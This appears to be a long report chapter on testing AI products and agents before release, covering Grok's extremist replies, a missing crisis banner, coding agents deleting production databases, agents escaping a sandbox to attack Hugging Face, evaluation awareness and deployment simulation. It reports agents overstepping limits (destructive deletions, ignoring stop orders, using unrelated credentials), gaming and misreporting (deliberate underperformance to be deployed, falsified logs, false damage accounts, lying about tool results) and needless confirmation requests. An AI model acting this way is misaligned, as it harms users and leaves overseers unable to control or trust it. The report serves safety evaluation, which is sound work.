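xAI (2025) said that its standard procedure was to test a new model by itself and again after connecting it to Grok's account on X. The later tests included the system prompt, the tools and a range of user types found on X. This would be a test of the whole product, as it existed at that moment.

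xAI then changed the product. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the model added eleven outdated instructions to the context, where they stayed for 16 hours. xAI said that other services using its models were unaffected.

To find the cause, the company ran ablations, removing parts of the system and observing what changed. It concluded that three of the instructions had together made Grok repeat and reinforce extremist views from the thread it was answering. The instructions were not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. This can't be the whole explanation if some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had prompted, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) states.

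Another possible cause is that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI gave no failure rates from its ablations, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. They also couldn't check xAI's testing of the next model, Grok 4, which xAI released without a system card (Fortune, 2025).

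After an earlier incident in May 2025, xAI promised measures to stop anyone from changing Grok's prompts without review. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers asked what those measures were. If reviewers looked only at edits to the main prompt, they could have missed instructions that other code added later.

A simple automated check would have revealed the eleven extra instructions before Grok answered anyone. In such a check, the developer saves the full instructions that reach the model, compares them with the approved version, and blocks the update if they differ. Testers could then have tried the extra instructions on a few dozen threads containing extremist posts. After the fix, xAI did simulate the threads that had triggered the failure.

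Testing known triggers was not enough, however. Within days, users who asked Grok 4 for its surname received undesirable answers. According to an xAI statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Grok had no surname, so it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. A test without web search would have missed this. xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity.

Grok 4 also often searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions, although its system prompt didn't include an instruction to do so. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), questions beginning "Who should one" produced broader answers than questions beginning "Who do you", so testers need to try more than one wording.

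### ChatGPT Health's missing banner

One study shows how much outsiders can learn by testing a finished product. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January. The researchers tested 60 clinician-written patient descriptions under 16 conditions each, collecting 960 responses, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

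The researchers also tested a banner that links to crisis services. In one case, a fictional 27-year-old patient said he had been thinking about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared every time they gave only his symptoms. When they added normal lab results, it appeared in none of 16 attempts, Ashwin Ramaswamy, one of the researchers, told Medical Brief. Based on those attempts, the banner would probably appear less than 17% of the time in that situation, at the 95% confidence level.

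In such cases the system focused heavily on the lab results, according to heise online's *ChatGPT Health*. But the published descriptions don't establish whether the model or a separate filter controlled the banner, so the exact cause is unclear. OpenAI could find out by testing the model and any separate filter individually on the same messages. In response to the study, OpenAI said it continuously updates the model.

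### How to test the whole product

Developers should test the exact build the public will use, with the same model version, system prompt, tools, filters and interface. They should check everything the user sees, because a test of the text alone would not reveal a missing banner. They should also save the pages the search returned, since the same query may bring up different pages the next day.

Developers should rerun the evaluations whenever they change the system prompt or the code that assembles the context. The paired test described for memory works here too, with the old and new instructions in place of the two memory settings. If running every evaluation after every small edit costs too much, developers can automatically run a few hundred fixed prompts, several times each, and then run the full set of evaluations if the results change.

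xAI (2026) says in its safety framework that it may run smaller evaluations after certain events, such as a model update, a serious incident or a new integration that materially increases risk. The list of examples doesn't mention changes to the system prompt. The framework deals with systemic risks, not with every offensive answer, but a code update like the one in July 2025 would not clearly have triggered a new test.

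To find out which part causes a failure, testers can remove one component at a time. Suppose they measure how often a chatbot gives a hateful reply, with these invented results:

| | Ordinary thread | Extremist thread |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved instructions** | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| **Extra instructions added** | 0.2% | 20% |

The extra instructions and the extremist thread together cause a hateful reply one time in five, but neither does much alone, so removing either one makes the rate fall sharply. Removing one component at a time can mislead testers when two components can each cause the same failure alone. Removing either one then changes little, because the other still causes the failure, so both look harmless. Testers can avoid this mistake by also starting with the bare model and adding components one by one.

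For products that use search, testers should replace the live results with pages they have chosen. They can ask the same question several times, each time with a different page, such as a reliable source, a satirical article, a forum joke, or a page with a hidden command for the model to ignore its instructions. They should also include pages about the product, a test that would have exposed Grok's surname problem once the meme existed.

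Finally, testers should supply no pages at all. Google said in 2024 that it had built AI Overviews to show only information backed up by top web results. But Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* that the overviews often appear even when Search can't match any pages. One such answer suggested that the query might be a typo, which is harmless, but a factual claim that no page supports would break Google's rule.

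### A hundred queries or millions of users

A hundred queries based on satire would very probably have exposed the underlying weakness, which was that the product could present a joke as advice. Google argued that nothing is quite like having millions of people use a feature with many new searches. That fairly explains why nobody at Google had tried the exact question about rocks, but not why testing missed the weakness behind it.

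The right queries look obvious afterwards, so a fairer test is whether testers could have written them knowing only how the product was designed. They could have for Gemini's images, because a rule about showing a range of people raises the question of when it shouldn't apply. They could also have thought to try AI Overviews with words such as "ignore", which are common in instructions to chatbots. Few testers would have guessed that normal lab results could make a crisis banner disappear, but the researchers found this by varying the cases systematically. Finding Grok's failure on 8 July required only a check of what the update had added to the context.

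All of these failures could have appeared without millions of users. Real use matters more for revealing new habits, such as the shift to conversational searches, which Reid said had happened faster than she might have guessed.

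## Testing agents that can act on real systems

A bad answer from a chatbot usually does harm only if someone acts on it, but an agent can delete a file or change a live database before anyone reads its reasoning. So developers test agents in a sandbox, where mistakes can't damage real systems. But the features that make a sandbox safe also make it different from the systems where people use agents.

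### How a sandbox differs from a workplace

Testers usually give a sandbox only the files and services that one task needs. A real company also has old branches of code, abandoned experiments and several databases with similar names. Tests in a tidy sandbox therefore miss wrong-target errors, in which the agent takes a reasonable action on the wrong object.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how vague instructions lead to such errors. They wrote 69 routine tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, and worded each in 32 ways. Five combinations of model and agent software attempted the tasks, and nobody approved individual actions. When the instruction named its target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted did the right thing and nothing more. When the target was vaguest, as in "the old one", 8.6% did so, and 75.1%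 changed a wrong object.

The agents acted almost as often when the stakes were higher, in 64.0% of runs where the instruction described a shared or live system and 65.5% where it described a contained one. The models included small ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and most of the instructions were deliberately vague, so these rates don't predict how often accidents happen at work. But testers who always name the target will miss a common error.

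Sandboxes also usually lack working passwords or access tokens for important systems, while a developer's computer may hold several, some of which give more access than their owner realises. In such a sandbox, testers can't see what an agent does with a working credential it finds while solving another problem.

Testers reset the sandbox after each run, so a deletion has no lasting effect. This hides how much harm a mistake could do on a real system, where the harm depends on whether the backups work, how long it takes to restore them, and whether the agent gives correct advice about recovery.

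Many tests are also short, whereas people may run an agent for hours or days, until the record of its work no longer fits in the model's context window. The software around the model may then replace older text with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. The summary can omit an instruction from the start of the session, and a test that ends before the first compaction can't reveal this problem.

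### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database (the one holding live data) of an app that Jason Lemkin's company SaaStr was building. By SaaStr's account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a ban on changes, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran destructive commands anyway, after some database queries came back empty. It then wrote that the data could not be recovered, but according to Fortune (2025), Lemkin recovered it manually.

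SaaStr thought the biggest problem was that Replit used one database for both development and live data, which SaaStr had not realised. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said such a deletion "should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of the two databases, better tools for restoring earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app uses the production database while the editor keeps using the development one. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted they would enforce a code freeze.

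Before release, Replit could have found the underlying weakness, which was that development work could reach live data. Testers could have filled an app's database with invented customers, asked the agent to do some development work, and checked whether any customer records had changed.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. It used a single command, which took nine seconds. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

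The agent used an access token from a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data. The backups disappeared along with the volume, and the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the businesses had no record of them.

Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway later recovered all the data, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway kept separate disaster backups offsite, so the agent had not destroyed every copy. Crane wrote his account before the recovery. He says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, but Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed and that Railway's process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. Either way, the token had far more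 power than its purpose required.

People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the API, the interface that programs use, deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is plausible, but a model can give a convincing explanation of its actions even when the explanation is wrong. Repeating the task in a copy of the environment and changing one detail at a time would give better evidence.

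Crane also quotes the first reply from Railway's chief executive, which included "We have evals for this". Abdelwahab describes continuous tests of Railway's own assistant, which asks users to review destructive changes before making them. If the chief executive meant those tests, they would not have covered another company's agent calling the API directly.

### An inbox too large for the test

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent built with OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete or archive, and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent began deleting emails anyway, and continued after she sent it messages including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW" (Willison, 2026). She had to run to the computer to stop it.

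Yue had tested the agent for weeks on a separate inbox, according to Goldman (2026). She said the size of her real inbox triggered compaction, which removed her original instruction. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while a later research account reports a loss of more than 200 emails.

The weeks of testing could not reveal this problem because the test inbox was too small. If Yue's explanation is right, a few thousand invented emails would have exposed it in an afternoon. Her failed attempts to stop the agent also suggest testing whether it obeys an order to stop in the middle of a long task.

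### Separating the model's error from the rest

The model made a serious error in all three cases, but the size of the damage depended on the system around it. With separate test and production databases, Replit's agent could have run the same commands and lost only test data. The agent at PocketOS could not have deleted the company's volume with a token limited to web domains. Yue's agent only needed to read her email to make suggestions, so she could have withheld permission to delete.

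Backups didn't prevent either database deletion, but they determined how long the loss lasted. PocketOS's customers had a chaotic Saturday because nobody at the company could reach the complete copy of their data.

Excessive permissions can also exist for months without an accident. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had turned off per-command approval for their agents while their computers held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables from production systems. The tables were temporary, the developers had authorised the deletions, and the company lost nothing. A review that counted only harmful outcomes would have found no problem, but a different task could have destroyed live data.

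### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

News reports rarely prove what caused an incident. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reports of agent incidents and used AI agents to rebuild 96 of them offline. For nearly every rebuilt incident, they also made a control version that lacked only the suspected cause, such as a shared database. They measured the effect of that cause as the harm rate with it minus the harm rate without it. A program checked the final state of the files and records, because agents sometimes misreport what they have done.

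Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported harm in 18 to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12% of sessions, compared with 15 to 35% for the other models on the same cases. This comparison leaves out 30 other cases in which Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies.

The researchers say they reproduced the harm in 89% of their 108 replications, but the five models did so in only 57 during the main runs. Older or weaker models reproduced it in another 23, and the last 16 required further rounds of changes and reruns. The rebuilding is also imprecise. When a different model rebuilt 11 incidents from the same records, the two versions gave the same result for only six on whether the hazard caused harm. The averages are therefore more reliable than the result for any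 one incident.

In the Replit replication, the models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions, while the records survived in all 15 control sessions. This is good evidence that a shared database is dangerous. It is weaker evidence of what Replit's agent did, because the models wiped the records by running a routine check of their own code, whereas SaaStr describes destructive commands that broke an explicit order.

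Of the 72 incidents that had caused harm in real use, 62 involved no attacker. By contrast, 88 of the 89 cases that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products involved one. Victims of attacks may be less willing to publish what happened, so the true share of accidents is uncertain. But a developer that tests agents only against attackers would probably miss much of the harm that agents can cause during ordinary work.

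The models seem to have failed mainly because they overlooked the hazard. When a warning after each tool result named the hazard and its consequence, the rate of harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An unrelated note of the same length left the rate between 83 and 98%. Someone has to know about a hazard to write such a warning, so this remedy is better for known dangers than for new ones.

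Requiring the user's confirmation prevented all harm in these experiments. But the simulated user approved only actions that the task called for, and real users are less careful. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Testers should therefore also test with a simulated user who approves nearly everything.

### When the test itself does harm

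A sandbox protects outside systems only if the agents inside it can't escape. In July 2026, OpenAI ran cyber evaluations, which measure how well models can attack computer systems, with tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes it intended to be isolated. Some agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, read the agents' messages and transcripts. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of its findings, agents given an impossible task had looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and 700 joined the attack, though nobody had directed them to. Hugging Face reported that they had reached internal datasets and service credentials.

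This harm occurred during the evaluation, so holding back a release could not have prevented it. Of the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues considered suitable for rebuilding, 30 took place in developers' evaluation environments. In 21 of these, the main cause was agents going beyond the scope of their task, although they may not have reached outside systems in every case.

Wang and colleagues reproduced only the coordination between agents, not the escape or the attack. They put 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers on an offline network and gave half of them a task they couldn't finish without a key that another agent held. When a line in a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for help. When that line listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted anything.

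In another run, 39 of 50 agents without a key messaged other agents despite a rule against it. That run also included a sentence about scoring, so its rate isn't comparable with 11 out of 35. Developers should therefore remove shared services from the sandbox instead of telling agents not to use them. They should also check the isolation before the agents start, watch for outside connections throughout, and be able to shut down the whole test at once.

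### OpenAI's tool simulator

When OpenAI tried to forecast how a new coding agent would behave, it could not practically make an exact copy of everything the agent might touch, because one session can include hundreds of tool calls that depend on changing files and services. Giving the unreleased model access to the live systems instead could have caused the harm OpenAI wanted to forecast, such as a leak of sensitive information.

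OpenAI's compromise was to run deployment simulation with a second language model imitating the tools. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes four aids that make this simulator more realistic:

- **The original session.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. It can also reproduce failures from the original session, such as a lost connection.
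- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator has the matching version of the files in a container, where it can run commands that don't need a network or other outside systems.
- **A database of past tool calls and replies.** These examples show what a particular tool normally returns.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a live service would probably return, but it can't change anything there.

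OpenAI tested the simulator on about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used the coding agent Codex. GPT-5.4 had produced the original sessions, and GPT-5.5 produced the new ones. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the real and simulated endings of a session in random order and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, the rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

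Researchers had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator and the judge, so the judge was not trivial to fool. But the result shows only that this judge could not tell the difference on average. The judge and the simulator used the same underlying model, so the judge may miss flaws in the simulator's output that a person, a stronger model or the agent under test would notice. The test also covered only the last turn of each session, so small errors had less chance to accumulate than they would over several days.

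A simulator's reply can seem realistic but get a crucial detail wrong. In the PocketOS case, a simulator with information about the token's purpose but not what it actually allowed might have replied that the agent lacked permission to delete the volume. The session would have looked normal, and the testers would have recorded a failed attempt instead of a lost database. The simulator's replies are also least certain when a new model does something the old one never did, because the original session then offers little guidance.

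OpenAI provides some more direct evidence. When it used GPT-5.4 to simulate GPT-5.4's sessions, the rates of misaligned behaviour were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This check matters more than the 49.5%, because the purpose is to forecast failures. But it can't establish the rate of very rare failures. By the rule of three, even 120,000 perfectly simulated sessions would be likely to include a given failure only if it occurs at least once in about 40,000 sessions.

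### A procedure for testing agents

There is still little evidence for any particular way of containing agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) found only incident reports and accounts from individual organisations, with no controlled comparison of the practices it recommends. The experiments by Wang and colleagues are a start, and the following steps draw on them and on the cases above.

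1. **Give the agent the least permission it needs.** For each task, list what the agent must read, change and delete, and block everything else. To see what it would do with more power, add decoy credentials that look real but only record each attempt to use them.
2. **Copy the real state.** Reproduce the size and untidiness of the workplace, including similar names, old files and full inboxes, and replace private information with invented data.
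3. **Make actions reversible.** Save a snapshot before each run. Then delete the copy on purpose, restore it from the backup, and record how long that takes and what is missing.
4. **Plant faults.** Include credentials that don't match, empty query results and a setting that points to the wrong database. OpenAI's researchers note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. Run each case with and without the fault, so that any difference has a clear cause.
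5. **Run the agent as long as users do.** Continue through several compactions, then check whether it still follows an instruction from the beginning and whether it stops when told to.

Testers should check files, records and logs to see what an agent did rather than rely on its own account, since Replit's agent gave a false account of the damage. They should also record separately whether the agent attempted a harmful action, whether its permissions allowed it, and whether anyone could undo it. If the agent tries to delete a database and a permission check blocks it, testers should count that as a failure by the model even though the protection worked.

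### From failures per session to incidents per week

To estimate how many failures to expect, a developer has to multiply the failure rate per session by the number of sessions. Suppose a company runs 2,000 agent sessions a week, and in 0.5% of them the agent could reach a production database by mistake. Suppose it attempts a harmful deletion in 25% of those sessions, a rate within the range that Wang and colleagues found for rebuilt incidents. If permissions let through 10% of the attempts and 20% of the resulting deletions can't be undone, the company would have one irreversible deletion every 20 weeks on average.

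| Event | Calculation | Expected number per week | Chance of at least one in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session with the hazard in reach | 2,000 × 0.5% | 10 | practically certain |
| Attempted deletion | 10 × 25% | 2.5 | 92% |
| Deletion that succeeds | 2.5 × 10% | 0.25 | 22% |
| Permanent loss | 0.25 × 20% | 0.05 | 5% |

The last column assumes that sessions are independent and uses the formula for rare failures. At a 5% chance per week, the expected number of permanent losses over 52 weeks is 2.6, and the chance of at least one is 93%. Halving any of the percentages halves the expected losses, so the company can compare the value of a more careful model with that of narrower permissions or better backups.

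The table leaves out the other 1,990 sessions, which could matter more. In the control sessions run by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm once in 549 attempts. At that rate, the company's ordinary sessions would add between three and four harmful attempts a week. But this estimate rests on a single case, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 20 a week. The company would need thousands of ordinary test sessions to narrow that range. It would take less work to find out how many sessions have the hazard within reach, by searching the company's computers for credentials that give access to production systems.

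## Replaying real conversations through an unreleased model

A forecast of incidents per week needs an accurate failure rate, and ordinary test suites are poor at providing one. They cover only part of what people do with a product. Test writers also choose difficult prompts on purpose, so failures are far more common in tests than in everyday use. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

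OpenAI's results show why difficult prompts are a poor basis for forecasting failure rates in production. Its Challenging Prompts evaluation consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Failure rates on this set could be converted to production rates if the ratio between them were stable, but it isn't. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 4.1% of the set's prompts about violent crime, up from 1.8% for GPT-5. In production, the rate of such answers fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses. For extremism, all four models had a failure rate of 0.0% on the set, although their production rates ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

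### How easily models recognise tests

To measure evaluation awareness, OpenAI gave complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the same model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 98.9 to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

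This shows that GPT-5.2 can identify a test when asked, but not that it noticed the test while doing the task. OpenAI therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for explicit discussion of being evaluated. It found this in 1.2 to 26.8% of samples from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, and in 0.018% of production samples. OpenAI also looked for a broader habit it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model. This appeared in 62 to 76% of alignment evaluation samples and 0.12% of production samples.

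Other models can recognise tests too. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones at rates well above chance, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026).

A model can recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without being asked only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A fall in such remarks is therefore hard to interpret. For example, Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment evaluations in 16% of samples in tests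 by Apollo Research, an AI evaluation company, compared with 43% for an early version of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised fewer tests or only mentioned them less often.

Researchers have instead tried to detect a model's awareness of being tested from its activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that each of six open models had an internal signal that separated test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the signal would pick out the test prompt at least 70% of the time. But it barely predicted which answers would mention a test, and on an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers did not mention one.

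Donnelly and colleagues tested such methods on an open model, Qwen3.5-27B. They trained it to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, without mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for reading activations, without using the symbol's meaning. None could reliably predict which answers would contain the symbol. For now, a developer can't confirm that a model failed to notice a test.

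### Whether awareness changes behaviour

In some experiments, awareness of being tested clearly changes how models behave. In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues added or removed remarks about being tested in models' reasoning. According to Donnelly and colleagues, this changed how often the models took covert actions.

The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar result from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic weakened the internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more. The result matters because Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned being tested in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3% for earlier models, according to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

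However, weakening such features may also affect safety directly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) examined this in the open model QwQ-32B. It identified the neurons (individual units inside the model) whose activity differed most when the model wrote about being tested. Holding these neurons at the level they usually had in the rest of the reasoning nearly eliminated the remarks, and the model also refused fewer harmful requests. But the missing remarks explained only 4 to 10% of the drop in refusals, while about half came from the same neurons' direct contribution to refusing. An experiment that suppresses awareness can therefore make a model less safe partly for reasons other than the loss of awareness.

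Other studies find a smaller effect. Donnelly and colleagues cite Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that adding or removing remarks about being tested changed the answers of open reasoning models only slightly, if at all.

Awareness doesn't always make a model look safer, either. OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied how OpenAI's o3 model developed, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. Remarks about alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples during training meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. Between the late part of that training and release, metagaming and misbehaviour changed together in two of the tests, but in opposite directions:

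| Test | Metagaming, late in training | Metagaming, at release | Misbehaviour, late in training | Misbehaviour, at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In the second test, the model had learned that a high score would keep it from being deployed, so thinking about the consequences gave it a reason to fail on purpose. The effect of awareness seems to depend on what the model thinks the test will reward, so a developer can't correct for it by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than test behaviour.

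Evaluation awareness is a good reason to distrust some test results, but it is not a proven cause of any known failure after release. None of these studies traces a failure among real users to it, and the best-documented release failures have other explanations. People who talked to the sycophantic GPT-4o during testing encountered the problem, and xAI changed Grok's instructions after testing it. To prove that evaluation awareness caused a failure, a developer would have to take one that users had reported, reproduce it in an ordinary conversation, and show that it disappears when the conversation looks like a test.

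This distrust already affects evaluations. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being evaluated so often.

Testers can make their prompts harder to recognise as tests. The abstract of *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) reports that open models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. It also reports that removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated this awareness, even in capable models. A more direct approach is to use conversations real people have had.

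### The five steps of deployment simulation

OpenAI's method forecasts the behaviour of an unreleased model X from conversations with a released model Y.

1. **Sample.** OpenAI picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each chosen message and everything before it, and removes the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** X writes the next response, in an environment meant to resemble the real product.
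3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Forecast.** OpenAI adds any important new kind to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for each kind, and counts how often each one occurs.
5. **Check.** If OpenAI releases X, the same graders label X's real responses, and OpenAI compares the results with the forecast.

OpenAI writes r_c(X→Y) for the rate of failure c when model X answers prefixes of conversations with model Y, and r_c(X) for the real rate after X is released. It forecasts that the two rates will be equal. For GPT-5.4, the prefixes came from conversations with GPT-5.2.

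The forecast can be wrong because people talk to X differently than they talked to Y, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. After release, OpenAI can separate these by having X answer prefixes from its own conversations, which gives r_c(X→X). The overall error is then the product of two ratios:

r_c(X→Y) / r_c(X) = [r_c(X→Y) / r_c(X→X)] × [r_c(X→X) / r_c(X)]

The first ratio on the right is the error from the prefixes, and the second is the error from the environment. Suppose the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 responses, X's own prefixes give 8, and the real rate is 20. The prefixes raised the forecast by a factor of 1.25 and the environment lowered it by a factor of 2.5, leaving it at half the real rate. The two errors can also cancel completely, so one accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation is realistic.

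OpenAI suspects that the large environmental errors for GPT-5.4 came mainly from generating the simulated responses with different software than it uses to serve ChatGPT users. It says it has since fixed this, so later forecasts may be better. Tools are harder to reproduce, so OpenAI developed its tool simulator for agents.

The method greatly reduced evaluation awareness. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. Metagaming and remarks about being evaluated occurred in simulated conversations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

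A lower rate of test awareness in simulation isn't necessarily a good sign, though. Someone replying in a forum thread on the paper explains that tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last looked, can make a model suspect a test, and thinks this is why awareness was lower in simulation than in real use. If so, the simulation probably left out some awkward situations that real users encounter.

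### What the forecasts got right

OpenAI applied the method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involved forbidden content, and the rest involved either misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools, or remarks about being evaluated. The table shows three useful and three poor forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 responses.

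| Failure | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

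The most impressive forecast was for lying about tools. The rate more than tripled from one model to the next, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. No method based only on the old rate could have predicted the increase. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases.

OpenAI also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of failure type and release. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some failures are hundreds of times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one release to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, compared with about 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast.

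The best evidence for the method is its record of predicting whether failures would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the real rate of a forbidden-content failure changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the Challenging Prompts. These cases come from three releases, two of which OpenAI analysed in hindsight. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right in all four cases and the Challenging Prompts in two.

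Three of the Challenging Prompts' six mistakes were on extremism, where the prompts produced no failures in any model and so predicted no change. The two methods differed in only five of the 13 cases, and the simulation did better in all five. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The simulation's advantage is probably real, but 13 cases are too few to estimate its size.

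A developer also can't know in advance which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. With all 27 comparable cases included, the simulation was right in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

To predict whether a rate would rise or fall, OpenAI compared simulated rates for the old and new models, so that an error from the simulated environment that affected both would largely cancel. Developers should do the same, because comparing a forecast with the old model's real rate can give the wrong direction. For GPT-5.4, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least a factor of 1.5 in eight categories. In three of them (harassment, contradicted facts and calculator hacking), the forecast was lower than GPT-5.2's real rate, but GPT-5.4's real rate was higher.

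### Where the forecasts failed

The simulation's average score was slightly worse than that of a forecast that assumed each failure would stay as common as it was with the previous model, although OpenAI had predicted that the simulation would do better overall. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 failures, including 8 of the 11 whose real rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but only 3 of the other 9. When little changes between models, the previous model's rate is hard to improve on because it contains no simulation error.

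The scoring rule also influenced the result. For a forecast rate p and K failures among N responses, OpenAI calculated

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)],

where a lower score means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. This rule gives most weight to common failures. The poor forecast for contradicted facts did so much damage that without that one category, the simulation would have had the better average. Rare but serious failures, such as help with self-harm, hardly affected the score.

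Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. For emotional reliance, for example, the forecast was a slight fall, but the rate rose to about 2.5 times its previous level. Forecasts that are too low can reassure a developer about a problem that is getting worse, whereas a high forecast may delay a release unnecessarily.

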